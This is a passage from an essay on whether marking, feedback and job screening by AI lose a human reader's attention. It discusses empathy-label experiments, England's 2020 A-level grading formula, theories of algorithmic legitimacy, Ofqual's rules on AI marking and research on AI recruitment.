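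The data from 455 people are public, and a Korean statistics course reanalyses them in cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*. On a seven-point scale of how heard they felt, people averaged 5.81 when a reply was labelled human and 5.13 when it was labelled AI. But they felt more heard by replies that AI had actually written (5.74) than by replies humans had written (5.17). These two effects nearly cancel out, and *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* points out that when the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by humans and AI.

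The nine studies in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) had 6,282 participants and used only AI-written replies. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. They rated a reply lower if they suspected that the supposed human had used AI. In the first study, with 725 participants, labelling the replies as human or AI made a difference of 0.34 standard deviations. Zhao (2025) repeated that study with 272 people and a different AI model in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, and found a difference of 0.47.

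A label can affect how good people expect the words to be, so these results may not show that people value a human reader for its own sake. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people who thought medical advice came from AI rated it 0.27 standard deviations less empathic and 0.28 less reliable. The identical-verdict test supposes that human and machine are equally good, but people in label experiments have no assurance of this, so some of them may mark AI down because they assume it makes more mistakes.

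Studies of students are less consistent. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) describes a 2009 experiment in which Lipnevich and Smith told some students that detailed comments on their essays came from an instructor, and others that they came from a computer. The label had little effect on the students' performance. In a follow-up, though, some of the students given the computer label discounted the praise because they assumed the program praised everybody. The paper also cites a 2026 meta-analysis that found no significant overall difference between AI and human feedback in either learning or students' opinions, although individual studies varied widely.

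Students' opinions of feedback may have little to do with whether they use it. For *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues gave 273 trainee teachers in Germany one comment each on a badly drafted aim for a mathematics lesson, written by an expert, a fellow student or a language model. The trainees had to guess who or what had written the comment. They recognised the AI comments only 36% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing. They rated AI comments most highly when they mistook them for human ones. But when they rewrote the aim, how much of the advice they took was related to the comment's quality and had no clear connection with who they thought had written it.

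Jacobsen and colleagues did not assign these beliefs at random, so trainees may have credited humans with the comments they already liked. Another experiment they describe avoids this problem by randomly labelling AI-written messages. In that experiment, 73% of teachers preferred the message labelled as a teacher's.

Vu and colleagues gave 27 beginning programmers two tutoring sessions each by text chat. They said that one tutor was human and the other AI, but the same person did all the tutoring. Students felt equally competent after both sessions, with a median of 10 out of 12. Their median rating of how well they got on with the tutor and felt cared about was 19 out of 24 for the "human" and 16 for the "AI", a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In interviews, though, eleven students doubted whether an AI could offer genuine connection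 or care. With the first ten students, the tutor knew which label was in use and may have behaved slightly differently.

### A value or only a preference?

All these experiments vary what people believe they are dealing with, whereas the relational argument is about what they are actually dealing with. In Rubin's studies, people who were told that a human was responding felt cared for by a person who did not exist. In Vu's, students who thought they were talking to an AI doubted that it could care, while a person was reading every word they typed. That person was aware of the students, but the students did not know this, so the awareness was not mutual.

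McLaren wanted his lecturer to have read his essay, not just to feel as if the lecturer had. Suppose he discovered that the lecturer had never opened it, and that a secretary had picked the comments at random from a drawer. He would still have had his moment of joy and his career in philosophy, but he would have good reason to be upset. If the feeling were all that mattered, universities could provide it simply by lying about who had marked the essays.

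Still, people can care about such facts when nothing of general importance is at stake. A fan might pay a fortune for a guitar that her hero played and nothing for a perfect copy. That is a preference, and selling copies to people who don't share it doesn't wrong them. To show that wanting a human reader is more than a preference, a defender of human marking has to say what a student loses when software marks her essay, even if she doesn't mind.

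*Do you feel like (A)I feel?* argues that the value of empathy does not depend only on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy is valuable whether or not the child thinks it is genuine. The article also suggests that attitudes to AI could change. So even if students in 2040 are happy with AI marking, they may still have lost something.

People's choices are not decisive either. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), people imagined sad events, such as a father's death, and chose between two decks of cards, accurately labelled "human" and "AI". They could choose again in each round. Across four studies they chose humans 57% to 62% of the time, according to *The AI Empathy Paradox* on Michael Inzlicht's website, but rated the AI replies higher. They may have wanted something from a human that the ratings did not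 measure, or they may have expected humans to be better and been slow to learn otherwise.

The experiments make it likely that many people care who wrote the words, regardless of what the words say. Whether they are right to care depends on arguments like the one about replies. But even if this is only a preference, it is a reason not to deceive students about who has read their work.

### Appiah and the tired marker

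An English teacher of 13-year-olds asked the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for *The New York Times Magazine*, whether it was hypocritical to grade with AI while forbidding students to write with it. The teacher thought that a student who makes an effort deserves undivided attention. In *Can I Use A.I. to Grade My Students’ Papers?*, Appiah (2024) answers that it is not hypocritical, because students need practice at writing, whereas the teacher does not need practice at grading. He thinks what matters is whether the software can reliably appraise and diagnose the students' writing and give them the guidance they need. Software may also have advantages, since it doesn't get tired and isn't swayed by expectations about a particular student.

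For summative grades, this is hard to answer, because a student who wants an accurate certificate gains nothing from a marker who was attentive but wrong. For formative comments, the positions of Appiah and the defenders of human marking are closer than they seem. He tells the teacher to review the essays with the software's annotations, check that the annotations are right, and note points to raise in class, and a teacher can't do this properly without reading the essays.

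Appiah adds that the time saved might go to things that only the teacher can do. The relational argument implies that reading students' work is one of them, though the teacher doesn't have to respond in written comments. If software drafts the comments on thirty essays and the teacher spends the hours saved talking to each student about their essay, the students may get a better reply than before. They will not if the school uses that time to give the teacher another thirty students. The MLA says that schools should not use AI marking to justify larger classes.

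Another reply is that many human markers already hardly read essays. Mark Shermis, who defended the edX software, said that its critics often came from prestigious institutions, where teachers have time to give good feedback. Mother Jones' *Can Computers Teach Students to Write Better?* (2013) agrees that a good reader with enough time beats any machine of that period, but says that "harried, mediocre readers" do most of the grading. A middle school teacher with 140 students told Education Week (2014) that his scoring software was not perfect, but that by the 67th essay he was not very accurate either. The professor who wrote the Hannah Arendt Center essay finds most grading stultifying, and admits to trying again with a difficult sentence if a trusted student wrote it.

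Sarpong (2026), in *AI no substitute for human judgement?*, makes the same case about exams. He argues that by about the 40th script, tired examiners fall back on mental shortcuts, so the 40th student gets a worse judgement than the fifth. He wants AI to check calculations and compare answers with the rubric, while the academic reviews the AI's criticisms and handles questions of context and ethics.

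As a claim about accuracy, this is a good reason to use software, especially for summative marking. It is also awkward for the relational argument. An exhausted teacher who skims an essay for keywords, writes "good structure, more evidence needed" and moves on has not replied to the student any more than the edX software would have. If the student comes to ask about the grade, a teacher can read the essay properly whether the grade came from a teacher or from software, so this doesn't favour the teacher's marking.

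Defenders of human marking should accept that their argument also counts against people who mark without reading, as many universities arrange for them to do. Schulz accepts this, and proposes smaller classes and more teachers who have time to learn their students' names. That would cost much more than software. A university that cannot afford it has to choose between tired humans and machines, and the relational argument gives it little reason to prefer the humans.

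### The relief of not being read

Some students would rather nobody read their work. When Vu and colleagues interviewed students, several said that a human tutor motivated them to work harder, but others felt under pressure not to make mistakes or ask too many questions. These students could make mistakes in private when they thought the tutor was an AI.

This relief makes sense only if they assumed the AI was not aware of them as a person would be. So it supports the claim that software cannot take part in the relationship. But it also casts doubt on the assumption that a student is always better off with the relationship, because a person who can recognise her effort can also be bored by it or think less of her.

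The relief matters most for drafts. A pianist learning a sonata may want to shut the door and play the hard passage badly forty times before she plays it to anyone. Similarly, a student who is still working out what she thinks has not yet addressed her essay to a reader, so software that points out a gap in her second draft has not taken the place of a reader's reply. She addresses the essay to a reader when she hands in the finished version. Hemmelgarn divides the work at this point, as the Arendt Center's professor would like to, with software commenting on the drafts and the teacher reading the final version.

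## Exam grades set by formula in England in 2020: authority without a relationship

In the summer of 2020, students in England got A-level grades for exams they had not sat, so there were no exam scripts to mark. Students usually take A levels at 18, and most university offers depend on them. On 18 March, as the coronavirus spread, the education secretary announced that the summer's exams would not take place. Each student would instead get a grade based on an assessment of what they would most likely have achieved, according to the executive summary of *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, an interim report by Ofqual, England's independent exams regulator. To do this for the whole country, Ofqual chose a statistical formula. Students received their grades on 13 August, and the authorities abandoned the formula four days later.

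### How the formula worked

Schools sent two judgements about each student in each subject, a grade and a rank, to the exam boards that normally set and mark the papers. The grade was the school's best judgement of what the student would have achieved if the exams had gone ahead (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021, *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*). The rank was the student's place among everyone at the school taking the same subject.

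Teachers' grades alone would have pushed national results well above those of earlier years, and Ofqual wanted a B in 2020 to mean what it had meant in 2019. So it chose a method that started from each school's past results and used the teachers' ranking to share out the grades. Ofqual's interim report calls this the direct centre-level performance approach, a "centre" being a school or college. If a class was large enough, the exam boards followed these steps:

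1. Take the school's results in the subject from 2017 to 2019 and work out the percentage of students at each grade.
2. Predict those percentages from the same students' results at GCSE, the exams they took at 16, using the national pattern of how GCSE results relate to A-level results.
3. Make the same prediction for the students of 2020.
4. Adjust the school's past results by the difference between the two predictions.
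5. Give out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
6. Turn each student's grade and position into a notional mark, then set national grade boundaries on these marks, so that results across the country stay close to those of earlier years.

For any one grade, the adjustment is:

P = C + r(q − p)

Here C is the percentage of the school's past students who got the grade, p is the percentage predicted for those past students, and q is the percentage predicted for the students of 2020. The term r is the fraction of the 2020 students whose GCSE results the boards could find. If they found results for only half the class, they made half the adjustment.

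The formula did not include the teachers' own grades, so in a class of 15 or more they had no effect on the result. Ofqual made an exception for small classes, because the results of a few past students are a poor guide to the next few. In classes of five or fewer, the exam boards used the teachers' grades. Between five and 15, they gave those grades less weight the larger the class was. They calculated class size as an average of the entries for 2020 and earlier years.

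### A class of twenty

Suppose 20 students at a school were due to take A-level history, and 60 had taken it over the previous three years. The boards have GCSE results for everyone, so r is 1.

| Grade | Past results (C) | Predicted for past students (p) | Predicted for 2020 students (q) | Adjusted share (P) | Students in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 10% | 8% | 13% | 15% | 3 |
| A | 20% | 20% | 25% | 25% | 5 |
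| B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 6 |
| C | 25% | 26% | 21% | 20% | 4 |
| D | 10% | 11% | 6% | 5% | 1 |
| E | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 1 |

The students of 2020 did better at GCSE than their predecessors, so the formula raises the share of A* grades from 10% to 15%. The teachers graded more generously still, giving five students an A*, six an A, six a B and three a C. When the boards hand out the available grades in rank order, ten of the 20 students get a lower grade than their teachers gave them, assuming the national boundaries change nothing further.

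Maya, who is ranked last, drops from a C to an E. Three of the 60 earlier students got an E, and the predictions give no reason to expect fewer this time, so somebody has to get one. If her teachers had ranked her one place higher, the E would have gone to a classmate.

According to Ofqual, 39.1% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' grades. Most of these fell by one grade, but 3.5% of all grades fell by two or three. A note on the withdrawn *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020) dates the reversal to 17 August. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) states that each student would then get the teachers' grade or the calculated grade, whichever was higher. Maya got her C back, and the few students whose grades the formula had raised kept their higher grades.

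### Inaccurate, unfair or illegitimate?

The grades had many faults, even if Ofqual had every right to set them. A brilliant student at a school that had never produced an A* had little chance of getting one. Private school students gained most from the exception that preserved teachers' grades for small classes, because small classes are more common at private schools. These are complaints about accuracy and fairness, and a better formula could have met some of them.

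Even if a formula predicted every student's exam grade perfectly, and Maya really would have got an E, she could still object that an exam grade certifies something a student has done, and she never sat the exam. The same objection applies to the teachers' grades, which were also predictions of results in exams that never happened. Yet students who protested against the formula called for the teachers' grades. They may have trusted their teachers' judgement more, but the teachers' grades were also usually higher.

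The popularity of the replacement is therefore weak evidence that anyone was entitled to impose it. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that many writers on automated decisions mistakenly follow the sociologist Max Weber in treating an institution as legitimate to the extent that people believe it is. The public once thought well of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal, but that did not make its conduct acceptable. Stone and Mittelstadt think public belief is an especially unreliable guide to the legitimacy of automated systems, because people get used to systems they deal with every day and assume computers are objective. They still think such beliefs are worth studying, since public disapproval can force an institution to change, as it did in 2020.

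Stone and Mittelstadt also complain that writers confuse legitimacy with fairness, accuracy, expertise or efficiency. Suppose you invest wisely and your friend wastes money on risky shares. You would manage your friend's finances better, honestly and with the best intentions, but you have no right to take them over. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, Stone and Mittelstadt separate *who* may exercise power from *how* they exercise it and *what* they use it for. Fairness and accuracy concern how power is exercised, so a perfectly fair grading formula could still be used by someone who has no right to use it.

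Stone and Mittelstadt then examine three theories of what gives someone the right to hold power, all developed for governments. The simplest is consent, which holds that power over people doesn't conflict with their freedom if they freely agree to it. But consent has to be informed and voluntary, and people often don't know how an automated system works or cannot reasonably do without the service that uses it. They conclude that consent is at best suited to low-stakes decisions. Maya did not consent to the formula. Ofqual published its details on the day she got her grade, and she could hardly refuse to have A levels if she wanted to go to university. But students have little choice about ordinary exams either, and few people deny that exam boards have the right to mark them.

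In the next theory, from the American philosopher John Rawls, political power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Defending those essentials takes *public reasons*, such as the equality of citizens, which people can accept whatever their religion or general outlook. Reuben Binns has proposed extending the idea to automated decisions. Stone and Mittelstadt object that public reasons were meant to settle the basic structure of society and usually won't settle the details of a system. For example, everyone might agree that grades should be fair and keep their value from year to year, but still disagree about how many students Ofqual may wrongly mark down to stop grades from rising in a single unusual year.

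Stone and Mittelstadt are most hopeful about democratic authorisation. On this theory, power is objectionable because it lets some people decide for others, and democracy reduces that inequality by giving everyone equal influence over who has power and within what limits. Citizens need not vote on technical questions. For example, parliaments authorise and regulate insurance companies without setting individual premiums. Since no country gives its citizens truly equal influence, democratic authorisation makes power legitimate only to a degree.

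Ofqual does quite well on this test. Parliament created it by statute, and it was carrying out an elected government's policy. The main doubt comes from Stone and Mittelstadt's further claim that a decider needs fresh authorisation when automation changes its power. Exam boards had long had the power to grade what candidates wrote, but in 2020 they gained the power to grade people who had written nothing for them. A minister had asked for this, but Parliament never voted on the formula. Even if Parliament had approved it, Maya would have had much the same complaint about her E. Either the complaint is not about legitimacy, or these theories leave out something that legitimacy requires.

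### Danaher's argument from opacity

One thing they might leave out is that people should be able to understand how others exercise power over them. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, calls a system of government an "algocracy" if algorithms organise the information behind its decisions and so limit what people can do within it. Leaving privacy aside, he argues as follows:

1. A legitimate procedure for making public decisions must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
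2. Relying more and more on algorithms limits both participation and understanding.
3. So relying on them threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher adapts the argument from David Estlund's objection to rule by experts. Even if experts would make better decisions, they may be unable to give reasons that other people can understand and accept. Danaher gives a small example of how algorithms can have the same effect. In some Amazon warehouses, software assigns each item to wherever there is space. The system is efficient and everyone knows its purpose, but the workers cannot find anything without it. Danaher fears that public institutions could drift into a similar dependence. He thinks citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors a system uses, as well as know roughly what it is for.

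Danaher thinks both outcomes and procedures matter to legitimacy. He weighs the loss of understanding against the possible benefits of algorithms, and does not conclude that governments should give them up. Algorithms may catch more tax evaders than an understaffed revenue office, and they may be less biased than officials if their designers are careful.

Ofqual's formula was far less opaque than the machine-learning systems that worry Danaher. It was a set of rules written by people, and the arithmetic in Maya's case fits in a small table. But it was still hard work to understand, since the method doesn't appear in the interim report until page 83. Chomanski (2022) describes a city council that has promised to consult the public before changing the law, and holds the meeting in a place that can be reached only by helicopter, so most people can't attend even though everyone is allowed to.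 Information that is public but takes rare skills or a great deal of time to understand is similarly out of reach, especially for poorer people.

But making the formula clearer would not have answered Maya's complaint. If she understood every step, she would know that she came last of 20 and that past results imply one E in a class like hers, which would give her a better reason to complain than before. The other half of Danaher's premise, about participation, comes closer to what was wrong. Candidates normally affect the decision by writing their answers, but in 2020 they could only wait for it. Writing answers is a much more limited kind of participation than Danaher has in mind, which includes being able to scrutinise the procedure itself.

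Chomanski replies to Danaher that human deciders are opaque too. The argument relies on a series of stories about Queen Oona, who is judging you for a crime. An ideal Oona weighs the evidence carefully and explains her reasons accurately. A more realistic Oona is harsher when she is hungry or her polo team has lost. Chomanski thinks you should welcome a wise adviser who never explains herself if she makes Oona's verdicts more accurate. You should also welcome an equally mysterious instinct of Oona's own that makes her more accurate still. Chomanski concludes that if the adviser alone would be as accurate as Oona with her instinct, you should not object to Oona deferring to the adviser whenever they disagree, because you get the same accuracy and no explanation either way.

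Chomanski supports the stories with research on real judges. In one study, judges deciding on bail said they considered many things, such as the defendant's ties to the community, but their decisions mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. If people's stated reasons are often not their real ones, demanding real reasons from software holds it to a standard that humans don't meet. The same may be true of examiners, since an experienced one can be sure that an essay belongs near the top of a grade and still struggle to say exactly why.

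This is a good reply to an argument that rests on opacity alone, but a weaker one to the relational argument, because Chomanski assumes that the case where Oona follows her instinct and the case where she defers "do not differ in other respects". When she follows her instinct, she gives a verdict she reached by considering your case, but when she defers, she announces somebody else's view. This difference is easy to overlook because the adviser is also a person who has looked at the same evidence. If a table of how people from your village have behaved in the past replaced the adviser, the verdicts might be just as accurate, but nobody would have considered your case.

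### Looking for a different ground

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, finds another weakness in Danaher's argument. Volkov accepts that opacity can make government illegitimate, but only when it results in rulers violating the public's rights or their obligations to the public. A minister who hides the reasons for a decision, for example, may be evading a duty to account for it. Algorithms do not seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that standards of legitimacy made for human rulers apply less strongly to algorithms, and that anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate needs new grounds.

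That conclusion is about algorithms that govern, but in England in 2020 people were still governing. Ofqual had duties to students, and it could not escape them by pointing out that a formula has none, so the old standards still applied to it. But Volkov's point matters for the relational argument, which starts from the same fact. If a machine can't owe anyone an explanation, perhaps that is because it can't stand in any relation to the people it judges, and perhaps this is why it has no right to judge them.

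The proposal would be far too strong as a general rule about power. Some schools with too many applicants draw lots for places. The draw greatly affects a child's life, and nobody involved relates to the child, but it can be a legitimate way to decide. A lottery doesn't judge anyone, though. Losing doesn't mean a child was less deserving, whereas an E is supposed to mean something about Maya's history. The proposal is more plausible if it covers only decisions meant to judge a person or their work.

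Even then, the events of 2020 do not show that machines in particular lack authority. Suppose Ofqual had hired a thousand clerks to work out the grades by hand. The clerks could have related to Maya, but their instructions would have given them no occasion to. They would have looked up the school's past results, counted down the list and written an E beside her name. It is hard to see what she would have gained. If her grade was illegitimate because a relationship was missing, it was missing because of the rule, whether a person or a machine applied it.

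### Examiners who never meet the candidate

In an ordinary year, examiners don't have a relationship with the candidates either. Schools Week's *Ofqual* reports a speech in which Jo Saxton, then Ofqual's chief regulator, said that England had 70,000 markers and 15 million scripts that year. An examiner in Leeds may mark the answers of a teenager in Plymouth whom she will never meet. If someone had to know a person to have the authority to judge them, every A-level grade before 2020 would have been illegitimate too.

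The distance between examiner and candidate is also deliberate. An examiner who recognised a name might mark her nephew too generously, or a boy she remembered as a nuisance too harshly. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, Williamson (2026) states that fairness requires markers to apply criteria consistently "regardless of marker or candidate identity". Hiding names is the simplest way to help them do so. On this view, relationships are a source of favouritism that exams exist to remove, and marking by software would remove what is left of it.

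The reversal in 2020 gives this view some support. Once students could keep grades set by teachers who knew them, the share of A-level grades at A or A* rose from about a quarter in 2019 to more than a third. Not all of the rise was favouritism. A teacher estimating a student's grade will probably imagine a normal day, but some students sit real exams on a bad one. And if three students each have a decent chance of an A, a teacher will naturally predict an A for all three, though on average one of them would have missed it. Whatever the cause, knowing the students did not make the teachers' grades comparable with those of earlier years.

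Defenders of the relational argument can reply that knowing a candidate is different from attending to his work. The examiner knows nothing about the candidate, but she follows his reasoning from one sentence to the next and notices when a conclusion doesn't follow. He wrote the answer for someone to read, and she reads it knowing that, so each is aware that there is another person involved. Anonymity hides his name, school and accent, which are the things most likely to bias her, and in a sense this helps her attend to him only as the author of the answer.

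The reply also explains what was missing in 2020. No examiner read anything Maya had written, and the boards worked out her grade mostly from other people's performance. But attention to the work may not be what gives ordinary exams their authority, because some seem to have authority without it. A machine can mark a multiple-choice paper by detecting which boxes a candidate has filled in, and hardly anyone thinks the result illegitimate even though nobody reads the paper.

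Multiple-choice papers are a special case, though, because the examiners judged every possible answer when they wrote the key. Similarly, in its policy on AI, Ofqual (2024) does not count computer-based marking as AI if human experts have clearly set out in advance how to award the marks and the system cannot go beyond those instructions. An essay can contain an argument that nobody foresaw, so someone has to judge it after the candidate has written it. The requirement of attention can therefore apply to essays without ruling out machine-marked tests.

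Exam boards create a harder problem by scanning scripts and dividing them up, so that one examiner marks question 3 for hundreds of candidates and another marks question 4. Possibly nobody reads everything the teenager in Plymouth wrote. Examiners attend to each of his answers, but no one forms a view of him as a historian, and his grade comes from adding up the marks. Defenders could condemn this practice, but it would be more sensible to accept that a candidate can claim only a reader for each answer, not one person who takes in everything he has done, as his teacher might.

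The reply has more trouble with a language model, which, unlike the 2020 formula, responds to what this candidate wrote. It processes every word and can detect a "therefore" that doesn't follow as well as an examiner can. If that counts as attending to the work, the reply rules out the formula but not AI marking. To rule out both, its defenders have to return to the premise that software is not aware of anyone trying to say something, and the argument about marking as a reply depends on the same premise. So someone can think the 2020 grades were outrageous and still welcome an AI examiner.

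Attention to the work may also be unable to make a grade legitimate. A retired historian who finds an essay on a train and marks it carefully still has no authority to grade it. In Stone and Mittelstadt's terms, attention concerns how a decider should use power and can't settle who should have it. But they allow that using power wrongly can sometimes take legitimacy away. If the power comes with conditions, a decider who breaks them exceeds that power. A referee may send a player off for a foul, but has no authority to send him off because players from his club usually commit one.

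If an examiner's power is the power to judge a candidate's work, a grade that rests on no judgement of the work is outside that power. I think this is the best version of the claim that the missing relationship made the 2020 grades illegitimate. But the people who define the examiner's power can redefine it, as the government did in the 2020 emergency. The claim then becomes a reason against redefining the power in that way, and an emergency might outweigh that reason.

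### The teachers' ranking

Maya's grade came partly from people who knew her. Her teachers had read her essays for up to two years, and they decided her rank in the class. If a relationship with the decider is what matters, she might seem to have had more of one than a candidate in a normal year.

The boards used very little of what her teachers knew, however. Her history teacher thought her work deserved a C, but the formula discarded that opinion and kept only her rank, 20th. Ranking also made favouritism harder to avoid, because the teachers knew exactly whom they were putting last, and students could not appeal against their teachers' ranking. The grades were therefore open to favouritism, which anonymous marking avoids, while making little use of teachers' knowledge of what their students could do.

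The arrangement also left nobody who could properly explain Maya's grade to her. If she asked her teacher why she had got an E, the teacher could truthfully say that she had given Maya a C. The exam board could tell her about her rank and her school's results. Neither could point to a weakness in her work that explained the grade, because no such weakness had produced it. In an ordinary year, an examiner who has never met the student can still reread the script and say where the argument failed. The teachers' involvement therefore does not justify the grade, and it shows that a relationship somewhere in the process is not enough if the person who has it does not make the judgement.

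### What Ofqual now allows

Ofqual told exam boards and other awarding organisations in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Its 2024 policy gives two reasons: the rules require a human judgement, and AI marking could be biased, inaccurate or hard to explain. The requirement of a human judgement comes partly from Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "A person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", quoted in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, a notice from the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications.

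In July 2026 Ofqual updated the policy to put more weight on innovation and growth. BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children, reproduced a notice of the change in *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, which says that "our regulatory approach remains the same". Awarding organisations may still use AI in other ways, and Ofqual is particularly interested in its use for checking human marking and training new markers.

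Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) explains the rule by describing high-stakes qualifications as a social contract. Students work for years with legitimate expectations about how they will be assessed, and at present they expect trained human examiners. Ofqual therefore has a reason not to switch to software even if the software marked equally well, because people who have relied on an arrangement can object when someone changes it without warning. The students of 2020 could make the same objection, but it would not protect later students. If Ofqual announced that AI would mark the exams of children now starting primary school, those children would never have expected anything else.

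Most of Ofqual's other reasons depend on how well AI performs. In January 2026 it judged that AI was "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking", and that current models lack true understanding and often cannot explain their marks reliably. Models are improving fast, so a ban based on their performance may not last. Williamson's paper accepts that there are principled arguments for AI marking, given the right conditions and safeguards. It asks for separate evidence for each qualification, since a system that marks mathematics well may mark English badly. It also warns that agreement with human marks is not enough, because a system could agree with examiners for the wrong reasons, for instance by rewarding length, since good answers tend to be long.

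Williamson leaves open how much human involvement would be enough if AI became the main marker. People might mark every answer a second time, mark only a sample, or just monitor the statistics for signs of problems. Someone concerned only with accuracy should choose whichever option catches the most errors for the money, which could well be monitoring the statistics. On the relational argument, it matters that no person reads the essays outside the sample, even if the statistics look good.

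## Job applicants interviewed and screened by AI

Some job applicants can now choose between a human interviewer and an AI. In a large experiment in 2025, most applicants given this choice chose the AI. If the relational argument is right, they may have given up something the employer owed them.

Philosophers applied the argument to hiring before that experiment took place. In 2019 the HR Research Institute published a survey of 484 human resources (HR) professionals about AI. The ethical concern they cited most often was the "dehumanization of the recruitment process", ahead of bias. In *AI Recruitment Algorithms and the Dehumanization Problem*, Fritts and Cabrera (2021) try to work out what dehumanization could mean here and whether anything is wrong with it.

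### Auditioning for an algorithm

To dehumanise people usually means to think of them as less than human, and Fritts and Cabrera doubt that the HR professionals were accusing software of that. They seem to have meant only that the process leaves humans out. That isn't wrong in itself, since a robot vacuum cleaner leaves humans out of cleaning the floor. So Fritts and Cabrera need to show why hiring is different. Their argument runs roughly like this:

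1. Employers have a real relationship with their employees, and a similar one with applicants.
2. In relationships between people, we expect others to value us as humans do, by weighing things that are hard to compare and by responding to the particular person.
3. A recruitment algorithm has artificial values, which its programmer supplies and which are much clearer than human ones.
4. So an employer that replaces its recruiters with an algorithm takes something distinctively human out of the relationship.
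5. This is a reason against doing so, though other reasons may outweigh it.

The idea of artificial values comes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that Twitter turns conversation into a game. People usually want many things from a conversation, but Twitter offers them the simpler goal of collecting likes and retweets.

Fritts and Cabrera imagine a dancer who has trained since childhood to audition for the New York City Ballet. While waiting her turn, she hears that the judges are going home and an algorithm will assess her instead, using film of her dancing and millions of other pieces of data. She might be upset because she knows how to reach an audience but not how to impress software, so she expects to do worse. She might also feel that even if she gets the job, the victory will be hollow, because nobody was moved by her dancing.

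Fritts and Cabrera think their objection is largely independent of the debate about bias, because removing bias from the algorithm would not make the dancer's victory less hollow. They even suspect that reducing one problem can worsen the other. Judges who can be moved by a dancer can also be prejudiced against her. If they had all had a bad experience with someone who looked like her, the same dance might not move them. Fritts and Cabrera suggest that employers may have to settle such trade-offs job by job.

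The claim about artificial values is the weakest step. A human recruiter who scores applicants from 1 to 3 against company guidelines also uses values that somebody else supplied and simplified. And a current language model does not rank applicants by a short list of weights that a programmer chose. Nobody can say exactly how it would weigh a dancer's grace against her earnestness, and Fritts and Cabrera say the same about human judges. The dancer could still complain that nobody watched her, but that complaint is about the algorithm's lack of awareness, not its values.

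A dance is also unusual because it is meant for an audience. Someone applying to answer a bank's phones is not trying to move the recruiter emotionally. Fritts and Cabrera say the two jobs differ only in degree. They may be right, but then a strong reason against automating auditions could be a very slight reason against automating call-centre recruitment.

### Before there is a relationship

Fritts and Cabrera argue that an employer and an applicant already have a relationship when the application arrives, even though they have usually never met and most applicants will never work there. They rely on the philosopher James Rachels, who argued that relationships are distinct partly because of how people in them behave and what they may properly know about each other. For example, an employer may ask an applicant what salary she expects, a question that would be rude from a stranger on a bus.

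But software can follow rules like these. It can ask about salary and not ask whether the applicant plans to have children, so the existence of such rules doesn't show that anyone has to be aware of her.

The relationship that might follow could support a stronger claim. Someone who applies for a job is proposing to spend much of her waking life working with the people judging her, and their response begins whatever relationship they go on to have. This describes joining a ballet company well, but it is less convincing when an outside agency does the recruiting and the recruiter never sees the new employee again. It also gives the best claim to the applicant who gets the job, and little or none to those who are turned down, who make up most of the people an algorithm judges.

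Rejected applicants can instead base their complaint on the job advertisement, which invites people to spend an evening on an application and implies that the employer will consider what they send. If the employer shredded half the applications unread, it would wrong the people who wrote them, even if it filled the job just as well from the other half. The dancer has a complaint of this kind, since she came expecting judges to watch her. But the complaint depends on what the employer led people to expect. A company that announces from the start that software will conduct the first interview breaks no promise by using it. Applicants can therefore claim honest and serious consideration, but it remains open whether only a human can give it.

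### Feeling like a number

Fritts and Cabrera also predict that some employees will find algorithms alienating and that this will damage their relationship with the employer, which experiments can test. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, report five studies of how people react when an algorithm makes decisions about staff. They mention that managers at Google once proposed using algorithms for hiring and promotion, but the engineers rejected the idea even though the managers could show that the algorithms were as accurate as people and more efficient.

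In the first study, 199 people recruited online read about a company that was promoting or laying off half its workforce. They rated the process as less fair when an algorithm chose the workers (4.21 on a seven-point scale) than when managers did (4.92). They assumed that the algorithm took more factors into account than the managers did, but gave less weight to qualities such as leadership and attitude.

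In another study, 197 students imagined going through a performance review that included a video in which employees could put their results in context. They rated their agreement with three statements, including "I feel like this evaluation process would just reduce me to a number". The average rating was 4.80 out of 7 when an algorithm did the review and 4.03 when a manager did. Adding a little human involvement may not help. In a study of bonuses, people thought the process was less fair when an algorithm set the amounts and staff could adjust them by up to 10% than when staff set the amounts and could consult an algorithm.

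The effect was much smaller among people with more at stake. Newman and colleagues told 1,654 employees of a large private university about a possible new way of deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. The employees rated an algorithm 3.35 out of 7 for fairness and a human team 3.52. Their ratings depended more on whether the process used numbers, such as hours worked, or qualities, such as leadership. In the last study, 213 students prepared for video interviews that they believed could lead to real job opportunities. Overall, they did not rate an algorithm as less fair than a human evaluator. They rated the human as fairer only when the researchers explained what the evaluator would look for, because the explanation raised the human's rating but not the algorithm's.

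An employee who feels "reduced to a number" may think the number leaves out something important about her, which is a complaint about accuracy. Or she may object to being scored at all by something that isn't aware of her, however good the score is. Newman and colleagues think most of their results have more to do with perceived inaccuracy than with disrespect. The decisions were the same in both versions, but participants believed the algorithm had based its decisions on worse information. So these studies, like the experiments that put different labels on the same words, do not apply the identical-verdict test.

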